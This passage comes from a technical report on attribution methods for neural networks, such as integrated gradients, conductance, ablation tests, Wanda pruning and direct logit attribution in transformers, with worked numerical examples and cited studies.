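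If the denominators leave out the biases, scores can explode in ReLU networks too. For example, a ReLU unit with contributions of 5.0 and −4.9 and a bias of 2 has an activation of 2.1. If its weight to the output is 1, it would pass back relevances of 105 and −102.9.

The usual remedy is to add a small number $\epsilon$ to the denominator, with the same sign as the denominator. In the sigmoid example, $\epsilon = 0.1$ halves the relevances to 13.1 and −12.9, so their sum falls from 0.525 to 0.26 and half of the relevance is lost. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between numerical stability and completeness. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that in ReLU networks, the analyst can avoid the division by computing the scores from gradients.

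### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by averaging the gradient over a path instead of taking it at one point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan devised the method for a network's inputs, but it also works for a hidden layer. The analyst chooses a baseline activation $r_j$ for every unit in the layer, moves all the units together in a straight line from the baseline to their actual activations, and records the gradients along the way:

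$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (a_j - r_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a_j}\bigg|_{\,r + \alpha(a - r)} d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered. For the last hidden layer, the gradient is $w_{jk}$ everywhere, so the score is $w_{jk}(a_j - r_j)$, which is the plain or centred contribution, depending on the baseline.

In the saturation example, with $h = 2$ and a baseline of zero, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying this by the change in $h$ gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output.

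When the output saturates, activation times gradient also underrates units that can substitute for each other. In the earlier example of two hidden units that each contributed 4 to a sigmoid output, it gives each unit only 0.01 if we score them on the output after the sigmoid. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline give each unit 0.44, the same as its Shapley value, and the two scores add up to the full change in the output.

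The scores of all the units in the layer add up to the difference between the output at the actual activations and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Completeness does not guarantee that a unit's score equals the effect of removing that unit.

A computer can't evaluate the gradient at every point on the path, so it takes a number of steps, each with its own backward pass. Melander and colleagues used 10 steps, which means 500,000 gradient calculations for 50,000 images, compared with 50,000 for activation times gradient. Unlike in ablation, the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of units in the layer.

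Too few steps give the wrong answer. With three steps in the saturation example, and the gradient taken at the end of each, the estimate is 0.67 instead of 1. The analyst can check for this error by comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change in the output, which should be equal by completeness.

### Conductance

A straight path between two sets of hidden activations may pass through combinations that no input would ever produce. Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore moved the network's input instead, from a baseline such as a black image to the actual image, and let the hidden activations follow. They defined a unit's conductance as the part of the inputs' integrated gradients that flows through the unit:

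$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \sum_m (x_m - x'_m)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_m}\, d\alpha$$

where $x_m$ is an input and $x'_m$ is its baseline value. Calculating this was slow enough that they limited one of their tests to 100 images.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a shortcut. Each difference $x_m - x'_m$ is the rate at which that input changes along the path, so by the chain rule the sum over the inputs reduces to the rate at which the unit's own activation changes:

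$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{d a_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, the analyst takes small steps along the path, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the unit's activation since the last step, and adds up the products. This takes about as much computation as ordinary integrated gradients.

For the last hidden layer, a unit's conductance is $w_{jk}$ times its activation on the actual input minus its activation on the baseline input, or $w_{jk}(a_j - a_j^{\text{baseline}})$. If pattern 2 is the baseline for pattern 1 in the invented network with hidden units H1 to H4, H3's conductance to output A is 1.60 and H2's is −0.01. H1 and H4 have zero conductance because their activations don't change.

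Some later methods average the gradient first and then multiply it by the unit's total change in activation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this approximates conductance only if the activation changes at a fairly constant rate.

This method can fail. Suppose $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(4x - 2)$ feeds the saturating output from before, and $x$ moves from 0 to 1. The activation stays at zero for the first half of the path and then rises to 2. The gradient of $y$ with respect to $h$ is 1 for the first three quarters of the path and 0 after that, so its average is 0.75. The score is therefore 2 × 0.75 = 1.5, although the output rises by only 1. Conductance counts the gradient only while $h$ is changing, and gives 1.

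### Adding scores across layers

In a network without connections that skip layers, everything that reaches the output passes through each hidden layer. Completeness therefore holds for each layer separately, and adding the scores of two layers counts the same influence twice. Adding the scores of ten hidden layers would give a total ten times too large. The same overcounting would occur with relevance propagation, which redistributes the whole output at every layer.

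Cross connections complicate this further, because a unit can affect the output both directly and through later units. For example, suppose hidden unit P has an activation of 1, a weight of 2 to the output and a weight of 3 to a later ReLU unit, Q. Q has a bias of −1, so its activation is 2, and its weight to the output is −1.5. The output has no bias or other inputs.

P contributes +2 and Q contributes −3, so the output's net input is −1. These contributions are direct effects, so an experimenter would measure P's by ablating P (setting it to zero) while holding Q at 2, which lowers the net input from −1 to −3.

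If Q can respond, zeroing P also turns Q off, and the net input rises to 0. P's total effect is therefore −1, even though its direct effect is +2. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline also give −1 if Q responds as P changes. Activation times gradient gives −2.5 because it does not account for the first third of the path, where Q is inactive.

Unlike the direct effects, the total effects don't add up to the net input. P's total effect is −1 and Q's is −3. Their sum, −4, counts twice the −3 that P sends through Q.

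### Tests against ablation

These estimates can be checked by ablation, which measures the effect of removing a unit. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared scores with the effects of removing filters (another name for channels) one at a time. In an image network, the measured effects had a correlation of 0.92 with activation times gradient and 0.79 with conductance. In a network that predicted the sentiment of reviews, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.88.

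They considered this comparison biased towards activation times gradient, since removing one filter makes only a small change. They instead used each method's scores to choose five image filters for training a new classifier, which was right 69% of the time with conductance and 57% with activation times gradient. With 20 filters, the figures were 88% and 84%.

Shrikumar and colleagues used handwritten digits to test how well a single gradient predicts the effect of removing many units at once, which should be harder than for a few. They reset the 10% of units in a layer that differed most from their baselines. The gradient times the difference from the baseline predicted the result as accurately as conductance did, with average errors of 457 and 458 in the first convolutional layer and 255 and 256 in the second. They warned that this may not hold elsewhere because of saturation.

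Dhawan (2026) ran a larger test in *FlyHack*, using a model of the fly's visual system with 64 cell types and 604 classes of connection between them. Dhawan disabled each class separately in ten trained versions of the model and measured the change in two outputs, the responses to ordinary motion and to a pattern that the model registers as moving backwards. To disable a class, Dhawan replaced each connection's signal either with zero or with its mean over movies showing other directions of motion.

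Dhawan compared these effects with integrated gradients and with a one-step gradient product, the equivalent of activation times gradient for a connection. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that the scores put the connections in exactly the right order:

| Method | Baseline of the score | Replacement in the ablation | Ordinary motion | Backward motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product | Zero | Zero | 0.90 | 0.89 |
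| Gradient product | Zero | Mean | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Gradient product | Mean | Mean | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Zero | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Mean | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | Mean | Mean | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The choice of baseline mattered far more than the choice of method. A mismatched baseline did less harm to the search for the most important connections, which usually scored well with either baseline. But even the best combination of baseline and method ranked only about 13 of the true top 20 connections in its own top 20.

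Integrated gradients probably did worse because it changed all 604 connections together, while the ablations changed one at a time. The integral would equal the ablation effect exactly if the path changed only one connection, but this would require a separate path for each connection and more compute than the ablation itself.

Silencing a whole cell type is closer to removing a hidden unit. Attributions from integrated gradients had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the measured effects of this silencing.

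Dhawan also kept only the highest-ranked connections and zeroed the others. Reproducing the model's behaviour took a median of 320 connections when they were ranked by integrated gradients, and all 604 when they were ranked by the gradient product. Ranking by the true single-connection effects also took 320, so even perfect predictions of single ablations would not have identified a small set that could reproduce the behaviour on its own.

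Arora and colleagues ran a similar test on the hidden units of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, using sentences in which the verb must agree with the subject. They kept the highest-scoring units, fixed the others at their means, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived. They compared integrated gradients, which took 10 backward passes, with RelP, which takes one.

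RelP is a form of relevance propagation that multiplies activations by modified gradients. It treats each nonlinearity as multiplication by a constant equal to the nonlinearity's output divided by its input. For the model's own activation function, this ratio always lies between 0 and 1, so it can't grow without bound as it can for a sigmoid. Where two activations multiply each other, RelP halves the gradient because otherwise each factor would get credit for the whole product.

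With RelP, about 200 units were enough to preserve the preference almost completely, and removing them almost eliminated the preference. RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost all comparisons, which also covered other parts of the model.

Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on a benchmark that scores the connections between larger components and replaces the discarded signals with those from a contrasting input. The benchmark's error measure is zero when the selected connections fully reproduce the model's behaviour at every size of selection. RelP and a one-step gradient product both averaged 0.08 over five tasks. The extra passes used by integrated gradients brought no improvement on average, with errors of 0.10 when the path ran through the inputs and 0.16 when it ran through the activations. Random selection scored 0.74.

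## Is the product a better measure than the weight or the activation alone?

Using the activation or the weight alone would be simpler, so multiplying them is worthwhile only if we can learn something from the product that we can't learn from either factor alone.

### Rescaling a hidden unit

In a ReLU network, there is a mathematical argument against using either factor alone. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $s$, its activation is $s$ times as large on every input. If we then divide its outgoing weights by $s$, each contribution stays the same:

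$$(s\,a_{ij})\left(\frac{w_{jk}}{s}\right) = a_{ij}\,w_{jk}$$

Doubling a unit's activation and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's outputs, but it raises the unit's rank by activation and lowers its rank by weight.

Suppose the hidden units H1 to H4 in the invented network were ReLUs. H1 has the lowest mean activation, 0.0625, and the largest weight to output A, 6.0. Rescaling H1 with $s = 20$ would raise its mean activation to 1.25, the highest of the four, and reduce its weight to 0.3, the second lowest. Its mean contribution to A would still be 0.375.

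Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, tested this on two trained image networks by rescaling every unit in the last hidden layer by a random factor between 0.01 and 100. Asiaee selected the top half of the units before and after rescaling, and divided the number of units in both selections by the number in either. One of the rankings used

$$\operatorname{var}(a_j)\,\lVert w_j \rVert^2$$

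which is the variance of unit $j$'s contributions, added up over the outputs. The overlaps were:

| Ranking | Small CIFAR-10 network | ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of contributions | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Variance of activations | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Size of weights | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Random selection | 0.33 | 0.36 |

After rescaling, activations or weights alone selected nearly the same units as before no more often than chance would.

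But nobody rescales a network this way in practice, and the product had little advantage in trained networks that hadn't been rescaled. When Asiaee kept half of ResNet-56's final channels without retraining, accuracy was 53.4% using the variance of contributions and 52.6% using the variance of activations. Keeping three quarters or one quarter of the channels gave differences of 0.2 points, both in favour of activations. In a small vision transformer, ten rounds of retraining after pruning hid any difference between the measures, and even random selection gave an accuracy within 0.7 points of the original.

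A measure can also stay the same under rescaling without using activations. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) scores weights by the paths through them. Multiplying the weights along a path cancels $s$, because the path enters the unit through a weight multiplied by $s$ and leaves through one divided by $s$. On an ordinary network, pruning by this score gave the same accuracy as pruning by the size of single weights. After random rescaling, pruning by size removed different weights and accuracy fell sharply.

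So the rescaling argument rules out raw weights and raw activations as general measures of a ReLU unit's importance, but it doesn't prove that the product is the best alternative. It also doesn't apply to sigmoid units, whose activations don't double when their incoming weights do. (And the plain product has a weakness of its own, since adding a constant to a unit's activation changes it.)

### Exception words in a reading network

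Bullinaria's reading network used sigmoid units, so any advantage of combining weights with activations has to be judged from the results. Cluster analysis and principal component analysis of its 300 hidden activations misplaced exceptions such as "give". One reason is that most words were about equally far apart. In a sample of 72 words with the letter "i", the distances between pairs had a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of only 0.8, so there were no tight clusters.

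Bullinaria then tried discriminant analysis, which uses each word's known group to find the direction in the hidden activations that best separates the groups. One group was words with the short "i" of "tint", and the other was words with the long "i" of "pint". The analysis separated 160 words perfectly, but it did equally well when Bullinaria assigned the words to groups at random. With 300 activations to combine and only 160 words, some combination will almost always separate the groups.

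Using all 511 training words with these vowels made the random groups much harder to separate. But the direction that separated the real groups still failed on new words, including ones the network pronounced correctly.

The network's own direction for this distinction is the difference between its weights to the two vowel outputs. Even with 14,766 words and non-words, discriminant analysis produced a direction 113° from this one, where 90° would mean the two had nothing in common. Adjusting the direction until it classified every word correctly only reduced the angle to 63°. In a network with 30 hidden units, the angle was 24° before the adjustment and 3° after. The larger network's spare units let the analysis separate the words in many ways that the network did not use.

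Bullinaria's earlier plot of net inputs, made by projecting the activations onto the output weights, did separate the vowels, including the exceptions. But this separation was almost guaranteed, because the net inputs must favour the right vowel whenever the network pronounces a word correctly.

Damaging the network gives a better test. When Bullinaria scaled down all the weights and thresholds, the words moved across the plot of net inputs in roughly parallel lines, so those nearest a border tended to cross it first. Most of these were uncommon words with irregular pronunciations, which the network began to pronounce as if they were regular. People with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, make the same kind of error. The net inputs therefore helped explain which words would fail, while the cluster tree had already put many of the irregular words in the wrong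 group.

This is good evidence for using weights and activations together, but weaker evidence for the contributions of single hidden units, because the projections sum those contributions.

### Contributions in ResNet-50

Melander and colleagues compared contributions with activations on a much larger scale in CODEC ("contribution decomposition"), which they presented at ICLR 2026. They used integrated gradients to calculate how much each channel of ResNet-50 contributed to the top logit for 50,000 images.

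They first measured sparsity, the extent to which a few channels account for most of the total. Their measure, the Hoyer index, runs from 0 when all channels are equal to 1 when only one is active. For $n$ channels with an effective number of $N$, it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{n} - \sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

Contributions were sparser than activations at every depth and became sparser towards the output. Melander and colleagues concluded that only a small subset of channels matters for each classification.

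But we should expect contributions to be sparser even if the gradients have little to do with the task. Suppose the effective number of channels is half the total for activations and half for gradients, and the sizes of the two are unrelated. The effective number for their products is then about a quarter of the total, because a channel needs both a large activation and a large gradient to have a large product. Greater sparsity alone therefore doesn't show that contributions describe the network better.

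The signs of the contributions are more informative, because a ReLU's activation can't be negative. In early layers, channels that strongly raised the top logit at some places in an image also tended to lower it strongly at others. This relationship weakened in later layers, where more channels had a mostly positive or mostly negative effect.

Melander and colleagues next looked for groups of channels that contribute together. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each image's list of contributions from a few recurring patterns, called modes. Each mode is a list of channel weightings, and each image scores zero on most modes. There were three times as many modes as channels. The autoencoder used only positive contributions, so the modes describe what raises the top logit but not what lowers it. The reconstructions accounted for 85% of the variance in contributions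 on average, and autoencoders trained on activations did almost as well, at 84%.

Sanger used principal component analysis for the same purpose. A principal component usually gives nearly every image a nonzero score, while a sparse mode applies to only some of them.

### Are the class correlations built in?

Melander and colleagues correlated each mode's scores with each of the 1,000 image classes to find out what the modes represented. Contribution modes correlated more strongly with the classes than activation modes did, especially in the middle of the network. One mode, for instance, had high scores mainly on pictures of pandas.

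Some of this advantage comes from choosing the top logit as the target. For a picture that the network classifies as a panda, the calculation measures contributions to the panda logit. The predicted class therefore goes into calculating the contributions but not the activations. The autoencoder gets no labels, but the network's predictions are a good substitute for them.

In the invented network, H4 has the same activation on all four patterns, so its activation can't be used to tell them apart. Its contribution to the top output is 2.70 on patterns 1 and 3, where A is the top output, and 0.90 on patterns 2 and 4, where B is. The contribution therefore correlates perfectly with the predicted class, but all of its variation comes from switching between H4's two outgoing weights.

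To measure this effect in ResNet-50, a researcher could fix every channel at its mean activation, keep the original choice of target for each image, and see how much of the class correlation remains. They could also use a target that isn't tied to a single class, such as the network's overall uncertainty. Melander and colleagues tried other targets and found similar sparsity, but their comparison of class correlations used the top logit.

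The comparison between contribution modes and the contributions of single channels avoids the problem, because both are computed using the predicted class. The modes correlated better with classes, so the autoencoder did find useful groups of channels, whatever the reason for the advantage of contributions over activations.

### Removing and keeping channels

Ablation is a stronger test because the network's response doesn't depend on how the researchers chose the channels. For each class, Melander and colleagues found the contribution mode and the activation mode that correlated best with it. They removed the channels with the largest weightings in each mode and compared the drop in accuracy on that class with the drop on another class chosen at random.

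Removing channels chosen from contribution modes did more damage to the intended class, so the researchers could disable the class by removing fewer channels. For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best-correlated modes, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left the others largely unaffected. The method also worked for a broader category, dogs. By combining all the modes that correlated with dogs, the researchers could remove ResNet-50's ability to classify them in several late layers with little effect on other classes.

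They also ran the reverse test, keeping only the selected channels. The network could then classify the chosen class accurately but not the others. This result is harder to interpret, because accuracy on black widows counts only pictures of black widows. A network that labeled every picture "black widow" would score 100% on that class and zero on the rest. The ablation results don't have this problem, since the network still had to classify the other pictures correctly.

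Contributions should do well here, since they estimate how the output would change if a channel were removed. The results confirm that these estimates are good enough to be useful in a deep network. But contributions were compared only with activations, so the results don't show that the product beats the gradient alone, the equivalent of a weight.

### A vision transformer and the retina

Melander and colleagues repeated the analysis on ViT-B, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and passes information between them. Here, activation modes correlated with classes better than contribution modes did in two of the three types of layer. Choosing the top class as the target evidently doesn't guarantee a higher correlation for contributions. (The target this time was the top class's probability instead of its logit.)

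Contribution modes were nevertheless better for ablation. In the second half of the network, removing channels from an activation mode could hurt other classes more than the class the mode correlated with. A channel can carry information about a class while lowering the network's output for that class, so correlation alone doesn't show whether the channel supports the class.

The ablation effects were weaker than in ResNet-50. In a transformer, most information can bypass any single block, and removing all the units of one type in a block typically reduced performance by only about 10%. The researchers added up each unit's contributions over all the patches, which they acknowledge may not suit how computation is organised in a transformer. The test was also fairly small, with six trials per layer, each using ten images from each of ten classes.

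They also applied CODEC to models of the retina. These three-layer networks predict how ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain, respond to natural scenes. The first two layers each have eight channels that represent cell types. Earlier work had found that the hidden units closely match recordings from cells within the retina, even though nobody used those recordings to fit the models.

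The researchers had no top logit to choose, so they used the surprisal of the ganglion cells' joint response, which is high when the response is unusual. Different modes drove the cells at different times. A cell's sensitivity to the image also changed with the combination of active modes, sometimes showing the familiar pattern of a centre and an opposing surround, and sometimes stripes or textures. These findings suggest which cells in a real retina may work together, but experiments on retinas would have to confirm this. The study mainly aimed to generate hypotheses, so its findings are not evidence that contributions do better than activations.

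### Pruning as a large-scale comparison

Pruning a network means setting some of its weights to zero to make it smaller. It gives a more direct comparison between the product and the weight alone, because a good measure should identify weights that the network can do without. The traditional method, magnitude pruning, removes the smallest weights. Wanda, introduced in 2023 for language models, also takes activations into account. In this report's notation, the score for the connection from unit $j$ to a later unit $k$, as *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) gives it, is

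$$|w_{jk}|\sqrt{\sum_i a_{ij}^2} = \sqrt{\sum_i c_{ijk}^2}$$

where $i$ runs over the words or pieces of words in a sample of text. The right-hand side is the overall size of the contributions that pass through the connection. Deleting the weight changes unit $k$'s net input by exactly those contributions. *QK-Wanda* (2026) accordingly treats the squared score as the cost of deleting one weight while the inputs stay fixed.

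Wanda compares only weights that lead to the same receiving unit and removes those with the lowest scores. It includes activations in the score because some units in language models have much larger activations than others, so even a small weight from one of them can make a large contribution.

The table gives some perplexities on Wikipedia text, where lower is better. The Llama-2 results come from *AWP* (2025), which takes its magnitude figures from the original Wanda study. The other results come from *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026).

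| Model | Share of weights removed | Intact | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50% | 5.12 | 14.89 | 6.48 |
| Llama-2-13B | 50% | 4.57 | 6.37 | 5.59 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50% | 17.7 | 2,583 | 53.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20% | 64.2 | 93.8 | 286 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 40% | 64.2 | 4,472 | 9,315 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50% | 64.2 | over 1,000,000 | 34,020 |

Wanda did much better on the Llama models. At 60%, the perplexity of Llama-2-7B was about 4,000 with magnitude pruning and 10.09 with Wanda.

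Gemma-3-1B is an exception. Borobia and colleagues write that Wanda was consistently better, but in their own figures magnitude pruning did better when they removed 20%, 30% or 40% of this model's weights. Wanda did better only at 50% and above, where both methods had ruined the model. Their magnitude pruning also ranked all the weights in the model together, while Wanda ranked them separately for each receiving unit, so some of the differences between the methods may come from the ranking instead of from the activations.

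Even where Wanda clearly performs better, pruning tests a narrower claim than contribution analysis makes. Wanda scores single weights, not units, and it measures the disturbance to the next layer, not to the model's final output. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes magnitude pruning as minimising the sum of the squared weights it removes, and Wanda as minimising the same sum with each term multiplied by the average squared activation. Wanda therefore ignores signs, since squaring makes a contribution of −2 count the same as one of +2.

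For the same reason, Wanda can't detect cancellation. It would give high scores to two weights whose contributions cancel, such as the earlier +5 and −5, and would probably keep both, even though deleting both would change nothing.

Signs matter more when the aim isn't to preserve every output. Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, pruned the last layer of ResNet-50 to help it detect images unlike any in its training data. They kept the 30% of weights with the largest average contributions, counting negative contributions as low. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the network wrongly accepted 58% of unfamiliar ones with all its weights, 53% after magnitude pruning and 35% after pruning by contribution.

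Sun and Li attribute the gap between the two kinds of pruning to the sign, because magnitude pruning keeps large negative weights. But their method also uses activations and magnitude pruning doesn't, so the experiment can't show whether the gap comes from the sign, the activations, or both.

### When to use weights or activations alone

Weights are a better guide than contributions to what a unit could do on untested inputs. A unit that is inactive on every tested input has contributions of zero, however large its outgoing weights are.

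A sigmoid unit's activation stays below 1, so its outgoing weight limits the size of its contribution. On the four patterns of the invented network, H1's activation never exceeds 0.10, so it never contributes more than 0.60 to A. If H1 is a sigmoid unit, another input could raise its activation almost to 1 and its contribution almost to 6.0. If only H1's contribution rose this much on pattern 2, A's output would go from 0.35 to about 0.99. A ReLU's activation has no upper limit and its scale is arbitrary, so the analyst would also need to estimate how active the unit might become.

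Unfamiliar inputs do activate units in this way. Sun and Li trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs and then showed it pictures of house numbers. Many units that normally contributed little to the "airplane" output now had contributions that varied widely from picture to picture. Averaging contributions over familiar photographs would not have revealed this.

Activations are a better guide than contributions to what a unit detects. The NETtalk unit that responded only to vowels would still be a vowel detector if all its outgoing weights, and therefore its contributions, were zero. If a unit connects directly to an output, multiplying by the weight only rescales its activations and possibly reverses their sign, so it adds no information about what the unit detects.

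In earlier layers, contributions can be misleading for this purpose, because the gradient changes with the input. A channel that detects edges may respond to every edge in a photograph, while later layers use only those that belong to the main object. A map of the channel's activations would show all the edges, but a map of its contributions might show only those that affected the answer.

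## Does the product work in language models?

Most hidden units in a language model are many layers from the output, but transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have skip connections that give every layer a direct route to the output. Analysts can therefore use the original product of activation and weight at any depth, without gradients. The product measures only what a unit sends along the direct route, which can differ greatly from the total effect of changing the unit.

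### Direct logit attribution

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream (768 numbers in GPT-2 Small). Each layer reads these lists and adds to them in two steps. First, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains the hidden units, works on each token separately. The MLP multiplies each hidden unit's output vector by the unit's activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

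The final residual stream is therefore the token's starting list plus everything the layers added to it. The model normalises this sum by dividing it by a measure of its overall size. Some models also subtract the average first. The model then multiplies the result by a final matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary, to get a logit for each possible next token.

Let $v_j$ be unit $j$'s output vector, $u_k$ the column for word $k$, and $s_i$ the divisor on pattern $i$. If $r_i$ is everything that did not come from hidden units, the logit is

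$$z_{ik} = \frac{1}{s_i}\Big(r_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j\Big)\cdot u_k$$

and unit $j$'s share of it is

$$c_{ijk} = a_{ij}\,\frac{v_j \cdot u_k}{s_i}$$

This is Sanger's product, with $v_j \cdot u_k / s_i$ as the outgoing weight. Researchers call the calculation direct logit attribution, and they also apply it to attention heads, using the whole vector each head adds.

*ACE* (2025) derives the same formula without the normalisation, and concludes that each unit's contribution to a logit is independent of the other units. With the normalisation, the contributions still add up exactly to the logit, but each one depends on the other units through $s_i$, which depends on everything the model has added.

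Direct logit attribution also leaves out hidden units at earlier tokens, because the model predicts the next token from the last token's residual stream. Those units can affect the prediction only through attention. *ADAG* (2026) measured the contributions of MLP units to the correct next token in 100 documents, including units at earlier tokens. In the first layer, the unit with the largest contribution was at an earlier token more than half of the time.

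### Why only differences between logits count

The softmax gives word $k$ the probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_l e^{z_l}}$$

Adding a constant $C$ to every logit multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by $e^C$, so no probability changes. The ratio of two words' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. A unit can therefore contribute a lot to the correct word's logit without making that word more likely, if it raises every other logit by the same amount.

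For example, suppose a model with a four-number residual stream and three hidden units, D, E and F, must continue "The capital of France is". D adds (4, 2, 0, 0), E adds (0, 0, 4, 0) and F adds (0, 0, 0, 8), for a total of (4, 2, 4, 8). The divisor is the root mean square of the total, which is 5. The columns of the final matrix are (1, 0, 1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1, 1, 0) for "Rome" and (0, 0, 1, 0) for "Oslo".

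| Word | D | E | F | Logit | Probability | Probability without F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Rome | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Oslo | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

D and E contribute equally to the logit for "Paris". But E contributes the same amount to all three words, so only D directly favours "Paris" over "Rome". To see this, the analyst can calculate contributions to the difference between two logits:

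$$c_{ijk} - c_{ijl} = a_{ij}\,\frac{v_j \cdot (u_k - u_l)}{s_i}$$

The result is 0.4 for D and zero for E, but it depends on the comparison word. Against "Oslo", D's contribution is 0.8. If there is no obvious wrong answer to compare with, subtracting the average of all the logits also removes the constant.

### Units that act through the normalisation

F makes no direct contribution to any logit, but removing it raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.47 to 0.56. Without F, the divisor falls from 5 to 3, which increases all the differences between logits. F therefore lowers the model's confidence without changing which word is most likely.

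Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found hidden units like this in real models. They searched the last layer of GPT-2 Small for units that had long output vectors but almost the same direct effect on every logit. They reasoned that, because training penalises large weights, these units must be useful in some way other than through their direct effect on the logits.

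They tested six such units and 100 random ones. First they fixed each unit at its mean activation, over 25,600 tokens of text, and measured how much the model's error changed. Then they repeated the ablation while holding the divisor at its original value, which left only the direct effect. The two measurements did not differ significantly for the random units. They differed substantially for the six selected units, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

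This is possible because about a dozen directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on any of the 50,257 logits that the final matrix computes from the stream's 768 numbers. The six units wrote almost entirely in those directions, as F does in the invented model. Stolfo and colleagues also found such units in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

They called these units entropy neurons because entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over words. They gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat, which the model could predict confidently by copying, and capped one entropy neuron's activation at its average from the first half. The entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. In ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the error when the model was right but prevented very large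 errors when the model was confidently wrong.

For a hidden unit in the last layer, an analyst can include this effect by recalculating the divisor. If the normalisation only divides, and removing unit $j$ changes the divisor from $s_i$ to $s'_i$, the new logit is

$$z'_{ik} = \frac{s_i}{s'_i}\,(z_{ik} - c_{ijk})$$

For F and "Paris", this gives 5/3 × 1.6, or 2.67. Units in earlier layers need more than this correction, because later layers also respond to them.

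Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, whose direct effects are easy to misread. These neurons raise or lower each word's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the word's frequency. If one raises the logit for "Paris" more than the logit for an obscure town's name, the reason may be only that "Paris" is a more common word. Comparing two equally common words removes this effect.

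### Layers that compensate for a missing part

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023, *The Hydra Effect*) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model as it recalled facts, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

They also found that late MLPs tend to lower the logit of the model's current top prediction. This could account for some compensation, because if an earlier layer stops raising that logit, the late MLPs may lower it less and offset part of the loss.

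A direct contribution can therefore overestimate the effect of ablation even if it correctly measures what the layer sent to the logits. Ablating the layer also changes the input to later layers, which can change what they send to the logits.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), by Rushing and Nanda, identifies the final normalisation as another source of compensation. Suppose an attention head contributes 1 to a logit difference of 4, and removing the head lowers the divisor in the formula above by 10%. The remaining contributions then grow by about 11%, so the difference falls to 3 / 0.9, or 3.33, instead of 3. The normalisation restores a third of the loss even if no later layer changes what it adds.

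### Layers that erase earlier output

Later layers can also remove something that an earlier layer added, even without ablation. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found that some attention heads in a four-layer transformer consistently removed the output of earlier heads. This may be because the residual stream has limited room, and removing information that later layers no longer need makes space for more.

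An earlier forum version of *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* compared the direct contributions of a "writer" head with those of the later heads that cleared its output. The two were negatively correlated, as expected if the later heads cancelled what the writer head had added.

Suppose the writer adds 2.0 to a logit difference and the later heads add −1.8 by erasing its output. The writer's direct effect is 2.0, but its total effect is only 0.2, because removing the writer would also remove the erasure.

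This example came from one very small model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found partial erasure in five of the seven families of larger models they studied, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. They recorded the vector each layer added to the residual stream for about 100,000 tokens, then compared every pair of layers using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.

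Where the effect occurred, the vectors from neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. If two neighbouring layers add vectors of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means the second cancels a fifth of what the first added. Vectors from layers further apart did not generally oppose each other. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and absent from GPT-2 and the Phi models. In one model, there was no consistent sign of it after 5% of training, but it had begun to appear by 21%.

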